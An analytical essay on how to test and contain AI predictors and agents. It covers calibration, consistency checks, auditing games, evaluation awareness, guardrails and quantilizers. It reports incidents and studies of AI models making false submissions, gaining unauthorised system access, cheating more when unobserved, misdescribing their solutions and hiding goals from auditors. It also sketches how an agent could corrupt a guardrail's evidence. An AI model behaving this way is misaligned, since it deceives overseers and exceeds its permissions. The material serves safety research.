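A bias that affects only rare safety questions barely shows up in a general test. If one question in 10,000 concerns serious harm, a random sample needs about eight million resolved questions to include 800 about serious harm. Testers can use a much smaller sample if they choose safety questions deliberately, but then they have to find out the answers.

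Suppose the guardrail checks a type of action that causes serious harm 4.1% of the time, but the predictor's estimate is 0.1%. An error this large relative to the true risk takes only about 40 outcomes to detect. If the estimate were right, the chance of any harm in 40 cases would be 4%, so a single harmful event would be suspicious. At the true rate, the chance is 81%. But to collect those outcomes, the ministry would have to take the action 40 times and cause the harm once or twice on average. That might be acceptable if the harm is a mild drug reaction, but not if it is a system escaping human oversight.

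Some questions never resolve. The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, but only one of these can happen, so nobody observes the difference. If the guardrail withholds an answer, for example, nobody learns whether releasing it would have been safe. Questions about someone's intentions may also never have an observable answer. Bengio and colleagues point out that a possible answer to such a question still has a definite posterior probability, fixed by the prior and the data. But nobody can calculate that probability independently to check the predictor's estimate.

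### Comparing answers with each other

Consistency checks are useful when the right answer is unknown. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for AI decisions that broke logical rules. They found a chess engine that gave opposite valuations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. In each case, the contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

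For example, suppose the predictor gives a 66% chance that the lung drug will cut deaths by a tenth and a 38% chance that it won't. These figures add up to 104%, when they should add up to 100%. Suppose the predictor also bought a ticket on each statement, for 66 pence and 38 pence, and each ticket paid 100 pence if its statement came true. The seller would collect 104 pence, pay out 100 pence on the one winning ticket, and keep four pence whatever happened.

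*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the same idea to measure how serious a contradiction is. It calculates the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against a market maker, a trader who starts from the forecaster's probabilities and adjusts the prices as people bet. For a statement with probability $a$ and its denial with probability $b$, the profit is

$$-2 \ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

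This is zero when $a$ and $b$ add up to 1. For 66% and 38% it is about 0.0017, well below the 0.01 at which the paper counts a check as failed. If the predictor instead gives harm a 0.1% chance and no harm a 95.9% chance, the gap is still four points, but the profit is 0.030. The measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1, which suits guardrail questions.

A predictor can pass every check of this kind and still be biased towards the new drug, as long as all its probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if it answers 66% and 34% when the unbiased figures are 62% and 38%, its answers still add up to 100%. A Scientist AI's training also penalises inconsistent answers, so it should remove many of the biases that these checks could find, and the biases that remain are more likely to be consistent.

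A more direct test for a drive is to check whether the predictor's answer about a past event changes when a clerk will delete the answer unread. This comparison needs far less data than a calibration test because the randomness of events doesn't affect it. If individual answers vary randomly by about four points, 25,000 pairs of answers are enough to detect an average difference of 0.1 points. The ministry could collect these quickly, without waiting for anything to happen.

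However, this test finds only drives that respond to the use stated in the question. A predictor that had learned to recognise artificial stipulations might give the same biased answer both times. Bengio and colleagues warn that their broader symmetry condition is also hard to check from outside. To show that a predictor violates it, a tester has to find futures that are interchangeable under the prior but that the predictor treats differently.

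### Searching for dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points to see what losses training tends to reach. They would then search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses, for example by red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. If they found many, the dangerous share of the worst loss band, $R_{\text{shell}}$, could not be as small as the safety argument requires.

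Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less. If none of $n$ randomly chosen predictors is dangerous, researchers can be 95% confident only that the dangerous share is below about $3/n$. After a hundred safe predictors, the share could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out a share above one in a million would take about three million. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments like this can refute the claim of rarity but can't certify it. To certify it, researchers would need an argument about the structure of predictors or a reliable way to sample from a loss band. Bengio and colleagues suggest methods from statistical physics for the sampling.

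Refuting the claim would also take some care. A red team searches for dangerous predictors on purpose, so finding many shows that they exist but not how common they are. If many ordinary training runs produced dangerous predictors, training might favour them even though they were rare to begin with. This would still undermine the safety argument, which needs both their initial frequency and training's bias towards them to be small. Researchers would also have to recognise dangerous predictors, and the formal definition of danger depends on the posterior, which they can only approximate.

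### An agent's mistakes are visible if someone looks

A single act can reveal a fault, whereas a single forecast can't. For example, a forged medical record is obviously wrong to anyone who checks it.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including the department's site for such tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

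The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective read it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of it on October 7 and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The minimal impact was probably one reason the tip went unnoticed for so long, because someone would have asked where it came from if it had sent detectives to the wrong street.

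More serious acts can also go unnoticed. In one of the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January 2026. The record of the intrusion had existed since then, but Anthropic identified the incident only after it found, in August, a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. In the wider search that followed, an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

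Nothing suggests that the models hid either incident. People noticed them late because of the amount of material and where they looked, which developers can improve. After the false tip, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

### When a wrong goal produces good behaviour

Looking through records helps only if the agent has done something wrong. An almost aligned agent does what its designers want wherever its goals agree with theirs, and the more competent it is, the more convincing its good behaviour will be. The agent that counted only treatment, for example, improved patients' lives until it had split the budget evenly. If an agent's goals would make it behave differently from what its designers want in one situation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 test cases has about a 90% chance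 of including none of those situations.

An agent that understands its situation may also hide the difference to avoid retraining, as in deceptive alignment. For example, an agent that gives no weight to patients' consent could ask for it whenever someone might be checking. More testing wouldn't reveal the problem if the agent could recognise every test.

Researchers use auditing games to test how well audits find such goals. They train a model to have a secret objective or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded in a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which the model had learned to exploit flaws in how people reward AI systems. In another game, auditors who could only observe the models' outputs failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

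A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, to test 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. Some withheld information when users might harm animals, others slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Several versions resemble almost aligned agents, since they behave normally except in one respect.

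The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many plain-text openings, which the audited model then continued outside its usual chat format. The auditor did worst with models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and whose training had explicitly penalised confessions. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs with these models.

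Tools that read the network's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. Pushing the model's activity towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they didn't have. The auditor also often failed to use good tools. It didn't try the simpler version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

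At these success rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that an agent has no hidden objective. Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden objective and audits never produce false positives. If audits catch 58% of hidden objectives, a clean result reduces the chance that an agent has one from 10% to 4.5%. If they catch 22.2%, the chance falls only to 8%. Repeating the same audit may not help much, because some behaviours are consistently easy to find and others consistently hard. With conversation alone, the auditor found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Some other tools raised that to 15 of 16.

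A real audit could be harder or easier than this experiment. The AI auditor knew there was something to find, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. But real auditors can spend more time on each model and combine several tools.

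### Models that recognise tests

An audit is informative only if the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being audited. This is becoming less safe to assume, because models increasingly recognise tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of using one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties this practice depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

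Anthropic looks for signs that its models recognise tests, both in their internal activity and in what they write. The forum user cheema (2026) compares the results for several models in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts contained signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier model Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether recognising a test made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

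In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the older Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. If the pattern is common, though, an auditor whose tests are easy to recognise could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

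peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. An automatic grader had flagged certain runs, but Fable 5.2's explanations made the flags look like mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code. The evidence was there, but a reader who relied on the explanation would have overlooked it.

A predictor may also recognise test questions, since historical questions with known answers look different from live ones. It has nothing to gain from treating them differently unless it has a drive. If that drive affects only its answers to live questions, the predictor could pass every test based on the past. Testers could reduce this risk by mixing in questions about events that happened too recently to be in the training data.

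### Measuring goal-directedness

A direct measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal would be useful. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. The calculation starts with a candidate goal, such as selling more of the new lung drug. For each possible level of success at that goal, it finds the most random behaviour that achieves exactly that level. It then picks whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does. A high score means that the system's success at the goal is unlikely to be an accident.

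Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two equally good drugs and picks the new one with probability $p$. Compared with guessing at random, the goal improves predictions of each choice by

$$\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The score is zero if the system picks each drug half the time, and 0.69 if it always picks the new one. If it picks the new drug 50.1% of the time, the score is 0.000002. For a small lean $\delta$ away from half, the score is about $2\delta^2$, so a lean ten times smaller gives a score a hundred times smaller.

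The measure therefore doesn't make weak drives easier to find. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a tester again needs about two million choices to distinguish a lean of 0.1 percentage points from chance. The tester also has to guess the goal, and testing many possible goals takes even more data. The measure is better suited to a competent agent whose behaviour a goal predicts strongly. Even then, a slightly wrong goal and the intended one may predict the agent's behaviour equally well until the agent meets a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

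*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises attempts to infer goals from behaviour. It also criticises attempts to find them in a network's internal states, because researchers have to search for objectives that no one has specified. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that a predictor has no goals. It matters less for the test with the clerk, because a tester can find out whether the use of an answer affects the answer without knowing what goals the predictor might have.

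### What testers need to see, and who might hide it

The agent's failure is easier to notice when the mistake is an ordinary one. A single forged record or false tip is enough to reveal it, if somebody reads it. If an agent does something clearly wrong in one situation in 10,000, checking 30,000 random situations gives a 95% chance of seeing it. A predictor with a bias of 0.1 percentage points could answer 30,000 questions without any answer looking wrong, and 30,000 outcomes would be far too few to reveal the bias.

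Concealment can reverse this. A competent agent that recognises tests can behave well in all 30,000 situations, and the auditors will have learned little. A predictor with a weak drive is less able to hide it. It keeps no memory between questions, so it would have to work out each time whether it was being tested, and keep its answers consistent with others it can't remember. Testers can also repeat a question thousands of times with small changes, which is much harder to do with an agent's real actions. A predictor that still managed to hide its drive would probably contain something closer to a competent inner optimiser than a weak drive.

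People may have reasons to hide a fault as well. The manufacturer of the new lung drug would benefit if the predictor favoured its drug, and might keep quiet if it noticed the bias. A company that sells forecasts may prefer to publish its overall calibration rather than its results for each drug. An agent's developer has a similar interest in making the agent's record look good, and often controls the logs outsiders would need to read. The ministry can depend less on both companies by keeping its own copies of every forecast, outcome and action, and paying someone else to check them.

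The faults of today's agents are often clumsy, so reading the logs promptly would reveal a great deal. As agents get better at recognising tests, their good behaviour under observation becomes weaker evidence of how they behave at other times. Evidence from a predictor's resolved questions doesn't weaken in the same way unless the predictor also learns to treat those questions differently. But the ministry often can't get that evidence for the safety questions that matter most.

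## Does either design fail gracefully?

A fault that nobody notices can still be tolerable if something limits the damage it does. Engineers do this in two ways. A machine degrades gracefully if it keeps doing its main job, only less well, after a part fails. For example, an airliner that loses one of its two engines can still reach an airport. A machine is fail-safe if a fault puts it into a harmless state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train.

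Fail-safe design works only when a system has a harmless state to fall back on. A train can stop on the track, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, which is why it needs the second engine. The ministry's predictor is like the train, because it can usually stop answering without making anything worse. An agent halfway through reorganising the lung clinics is closer to the aircraft, because stopping there could itself do harm.

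### Withholding an answer

The Scientist AI's harmless fallback is a "no prediction" symbol, which the scaffold returns in place of risky answers. Bengio and colleagues (2026) also recommend withholding safety-critical answers when the predictor is very uncertain.

This fallback works only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose the scaffold withholds one answer in ten. In a normal week, doctors who get no forecast ask a colleague. During an epidemic with 10,000 patients, 1,000 would get no forecast, and if the delay raised their risk of dying by one percentage point, about ten more of them would die. The ministry would then need a different default, such as the last treatment guideline its experts approved. A guardrail that checks an agent's actions also needs such a cautious default.

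A stricter design limits the possible answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an oracle limited to choosing from a short list of answers its operators believe to be safe. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle has the goal of escaping and that at least one possible output would lead people to release it. If the list contains no such output, the oracle can't escape, however strong its drive. If the ministry asks which of three approved drugs to buy, a hostile oracle can do no worse than name the worst of the three. But it also can't suggest a fourth drug, even a better one, and a thousand individually acceptable choices could still all favour the same manufacturer.

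### Small risks that add up

The guardrail has the same weakness, since it checks answers one at a time. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by at most 0.001. If 10,000 answers each raise it by the full amount and the effects are additive, the log-odds rise by 10. This multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so odds of one to a million become about one to 45.

The total risk from several answers may differ from the sum of their individual risks. When several answers contribute to the same risk, the later ones may add little. Two answers may also be harmless separately but dangerous together, like the two halves of a recipe for a poison. The guardrail can recognise the second half as dangerous only if its input includes the first, and the 2026 design makes the history of earlier answers an optional input.

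Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers. If the whole deployment may add at most 1 to the log-odds, each of 10,000 answers may add 0.0001. An answer could then raise a 1% risk only to 1.0001%. Nobody can estimate risks that precisely, and if the designers add a realistic margin for error, the guardrail will withhold every answer.

A running budget, which counts only the risk each answer adds, is more practical. If 9,990 answers add nothing, the other ten can add 0.1 each. But the budget relies on the predictor's own estimates. If the predictor underestimates every increase by 0.001, it could add 10 to the log-odds over 10,000 answers while the recorded total stays at zero.

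### What more computation guarantees

The 2026 paper includes a simple result about what happens as training continues. Let $Q_t$ be the predictor after an amount of training computation $t$, and let $a_H$ be its residual risk, the log-odds of harm that its answers add over a whole deployment. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

The equality holds if the predictor converges to the posterior $P_n$, because its guarded answers then converge to the posterior's. The inequality is an assumption that the posterior's guarded answers are safe enough over the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues offer this result to readers who doubt the premise behind the $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ bound, that training adds few dangerous predictors.

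More computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior but doesn't improve the posterior, which depends only on the prior and the data. The result also doesn't establish how fast the risk falls, or whether it rises along the way. The accuracy assumption is only that the share of questions with sizeable errors shrinks towards zero, so a few large errors could remain at any actual stage of training.

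Real predictors never reach the limit, so it matters how much risk a given error allows. Suppose the guardrail's estimate of the added risk is never more than $\varepsilon$ below the posterior's. Then every answer it releases adds less risk than the threshold plus $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 0.001 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002, no released answer adds more than 0.003. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the possible excess over the threshold, so the guardrail fails gracefully in the engineer's sense.

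However, it requires a limit on the error for every question. An average log-odds error of 0.002 over 10,000 questions could come from 9,999 perfect estimates and one that is off by 20, which is enough for the guardrail to treat near-certain harm as a one-in-a-million risk.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

Even an exact posterior can underestimate a danger, because it averages over many theories of how the world works and the true one may be in the minority. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The others may outvote that expert's correct warning, but the committee can't underestimate the risk if it acts on the most alarming forecast from any credible member.

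The 2024 paper ranks theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as credible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of the true theory and $\delta$ an acceptable chance of failure. If $\alpha < \delta\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest estimate of harm among the credible theories is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

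The proof uses the number 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. On average, this number doesn't rise as data arrive, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never does, the true theory's posterior probability stays above $\delta\pi$, and so above $\alpha$. Since the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always stays on the list.

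Suppose a guardrail has four theories about a proposed change to the lung clinics, each with a prior probability of 25%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

The posterior average is 3.8%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the change. If the ministry accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, $\alpha$ can be almost 2.5%, which excludes theory D, and the cautious estimate is 20%. If it accepts only a 5% chance, $\alpha$ must be below 1.25%, theory D stays, and the estimate rises to 90%. With millions of theories instead of four, each would have a far smaller prior probability, and the guardrail would have to include some very unlikely ones.

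The 2024 paper tested the rule in a small game. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and learns about their rewards as it goes, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were common. Intermediate values worked about as well as the plain posterior average. Small risks added up here too. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

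The guarantee itself doesn't fail gracefully. It requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, as Bengio and colleagues state. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note written for the forum LessWrong, objects that without this condition the bound no longer holds at all, and that checking the condition is about as hard as the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its ban on text written with language models, but the objection is sound. The 2024 paper points out that with independent data, the posterior would settle on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can fit the data better than its rivals and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

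Other forum critics doubt that such a cautious system would be useful. The theory that "anything people don't understand is harmful" fits past experience fairly well and would block most new ideas. The developers would then be tempted to raise $\alpha$ until the system became useful, which would remove much of the protection. They would also have to approximate the posterior, perhaps by training several networks separately. If each network is effectively a random draw from the posterior, then about 90% of the time, ten networks will all miss a theory that has a 1% probability.

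### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

An agent's designers can reduce the damage from a wrong goal by limiting how hard the agent pursues it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design for this called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans that the ministry's own officials might propose. It ranks them by how well they serve the agent's goal and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$.

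Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, and let $c(a)$ be its harm, which is never negative. Restricting the choice to the best fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each action in that fraction by $1/q$ and reduces the rest to zero. The quantilizer's probability $p(a)$ is therefore at most $\gamma(a)/q$ for every action, and

$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

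The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. If one official plan in a million is disastrous and $q$ is 0.01, the chance that the quantilizer picks a disastrous plan is at most one in 10,000. The chance is that high only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%.

The bound doesn't depend on the agent's goal. With $q = 0.01$, even an agent that gives no weight to relieving breathlessness abandons relief at most 100 times as often as the officials would. The bound also covers the risk that a mild agent hands its work to a ruthless one, provided officials would almost never do that. MIRI reports that Taylor showed no other method with the same limit on harm does better. To guarantee the limit for every possible kind of harm, a method can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so it does best by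 raising the highest-ranked actions to that maximum.

Limiting the chance of disaster makes a quantilizer less effective. If the quality of the officials' plans follows a bell curve, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks plans that are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than the typical plan. Lowering $q$ to one in a million raises that average only to 5.0, but it raises the bound on the chance of disaster to 100%, which is no protection. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to generate about $1/q$ plans and keep the best, so the second version also needs about a million plans per decision instead of about a hundred. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that the method takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings, and that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its trusted distribution to the extent that it is more powerful.

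The sacrifice may be small for some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose measured reward is sometimes false. It speculates that in one of its examples, a quantilizing agent could give up only about 20% of the measured reward and choose at random from a wide range of winning strategies. A quantilizing agent that can tamper with its reward signal might have to give up much more, since tampering could score far higher than honest work. But it could still earn more true reward than an agent that maximises the signal.

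The bound fails if the trusted distribution isn't trustworthy. Developers would probably train a predictor to imitate the officials, and the quantilizer would multiply that predictor's errors. If no official would ever falsify death records but the predictor gives that plan a one-in-a-million chance, the quantilizer may choose it once in 10,000 decisions. The bound also concerns expected harm, so it is useless if a very rare action is harmful enough to make the trusted distribution's expected harm enormous.

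Repetition weakens the protection further. A one-in-10,000 risk taken 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% for the officials. The protection is also weaker against disasters that require several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each of which an official would take once in 1,000 times. If the quantilizer chooses separately at each step, it may take each step once in 10 times, so the chance of all three rises from one in a billion to one in 1,000. Quantilizing over whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100 again, but the agent would have to fix its plan in advance.

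### Does capability make predictors safer and agents more dangerous?

A misaligned agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable if its goal omits something irreplaceable, but if it only weights every goal slightly wrongly, the loss stays limited. Quantilizing caps the chance of a disastrous plan for either kind of error. If the agent ranks plans so badly that its choice is effectively random, it picks a disastrous plan one time in a million, as the officials would. If it ranks them perfectly by a harmful goal, the rate is one in 10,000, and no amount of skill at ranking can raise it further. The cap changes only if developers change $q$ or the trusted distribution, for example by imitating more capable people whose mistakes could do more damage.

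More computation should reduce a predictor's errors, but people will probably also rely more on a better predictor. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation halves the predictor's lean towards the new lung drug and triples the number of patients whose doctors consult it. The number of prescriptions that the lean changes then grows by half each time (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), which makes the predictor more likely to tip a close national contract. The direct harm to patients still falls by a quarter, because each changed prescription does half as much harm (3 × 0.5² = 0.75). Both effects shrink only if the lean falls by a larger factor than the number of patients grows.

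A commenter on the 2025 paper objected that extra computation could also bring back some of the agency that clean training is meant to avoid. A larger network or longer training gives planning and goals more opportunity to develop. For example, if clean training produced a tenth as much goal-directedness per unit of computation but needed ten times as much computation to reach a given ability, its advantage would disappear.

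Bengio and colleagues partly answer this in their 2026 paper. Contextualized data contains all the information in the original text, so a predictor with the same architecture, data and computation as an ordinary language model should, in principle, be able to predict text equally well. They describe this as an engineering requirement that they haven't verified. The argument also doesn't cover the abilities that today's models gain from later training on outcomes. For those, Bengio and colleagues would put the planning in the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

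Extra computation may mainly bring the predictor closer to a posterior that has no goals, or it may also strengthen the drives that pull the predictor away from that posterior, as the objection claims. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to train predictors of several sizes and measure the coordinated errors in each.

### When the guard makes the same mistakes

Bengio told Wiblin that in the short term, a non-agentic predictor could improve the guardrails that companies already place around agents they don't trust. Combining the two designs helps only if the predictor doesn't fail at the same time as the agent. A shared cause could make both fail, just as contaminated fuel can stop both of an aircraft's engines.

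Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions, and tests show that the guardrail misses one harmful action in 100. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 decisions. But the agent and the guardrail may have learned from the same medical records, which barely cover patients with unusual combinations of diseases. If the agent's harmful proposals all concern such patients, and the guardrail misses 90% of those proposals, one gets through about every 1,100 decisions, 90 times as often as the tests suggested. The tests could still be accurate for the harmful actions that testers invented, because the agent proposes different ones.

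A guardrail is more useful against an agent that has the right facts and the wrong goal. If the agent ignores patients' consent, an accurate predictor can still recognise that a patient hasn't consented. But such an agent may search for cases the guardrail gets wrong. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists this as an open problem. Their guarantee for the cautious guardrail assumes exact posteriors, so it doesn't cover errors in a neural network's estimates.

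The agent might also corrupt the evidence the guardrail learns from. Suppose the guardrail learns about harm from hospital death records. A theory that predicts deaths and a theory that predicts recorded deaths fit the data equally well until somebody falsifies a record. With a small enough $\alpha$, the cautious guardrail very probably keeps both theories. It can then block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real deaths counts tampering as harmful. If that attempt succeeds, the false record counts as evidence for the wrong theory, the one about recorded deaths, and the guardrail becomes less likely to block the next attempt.
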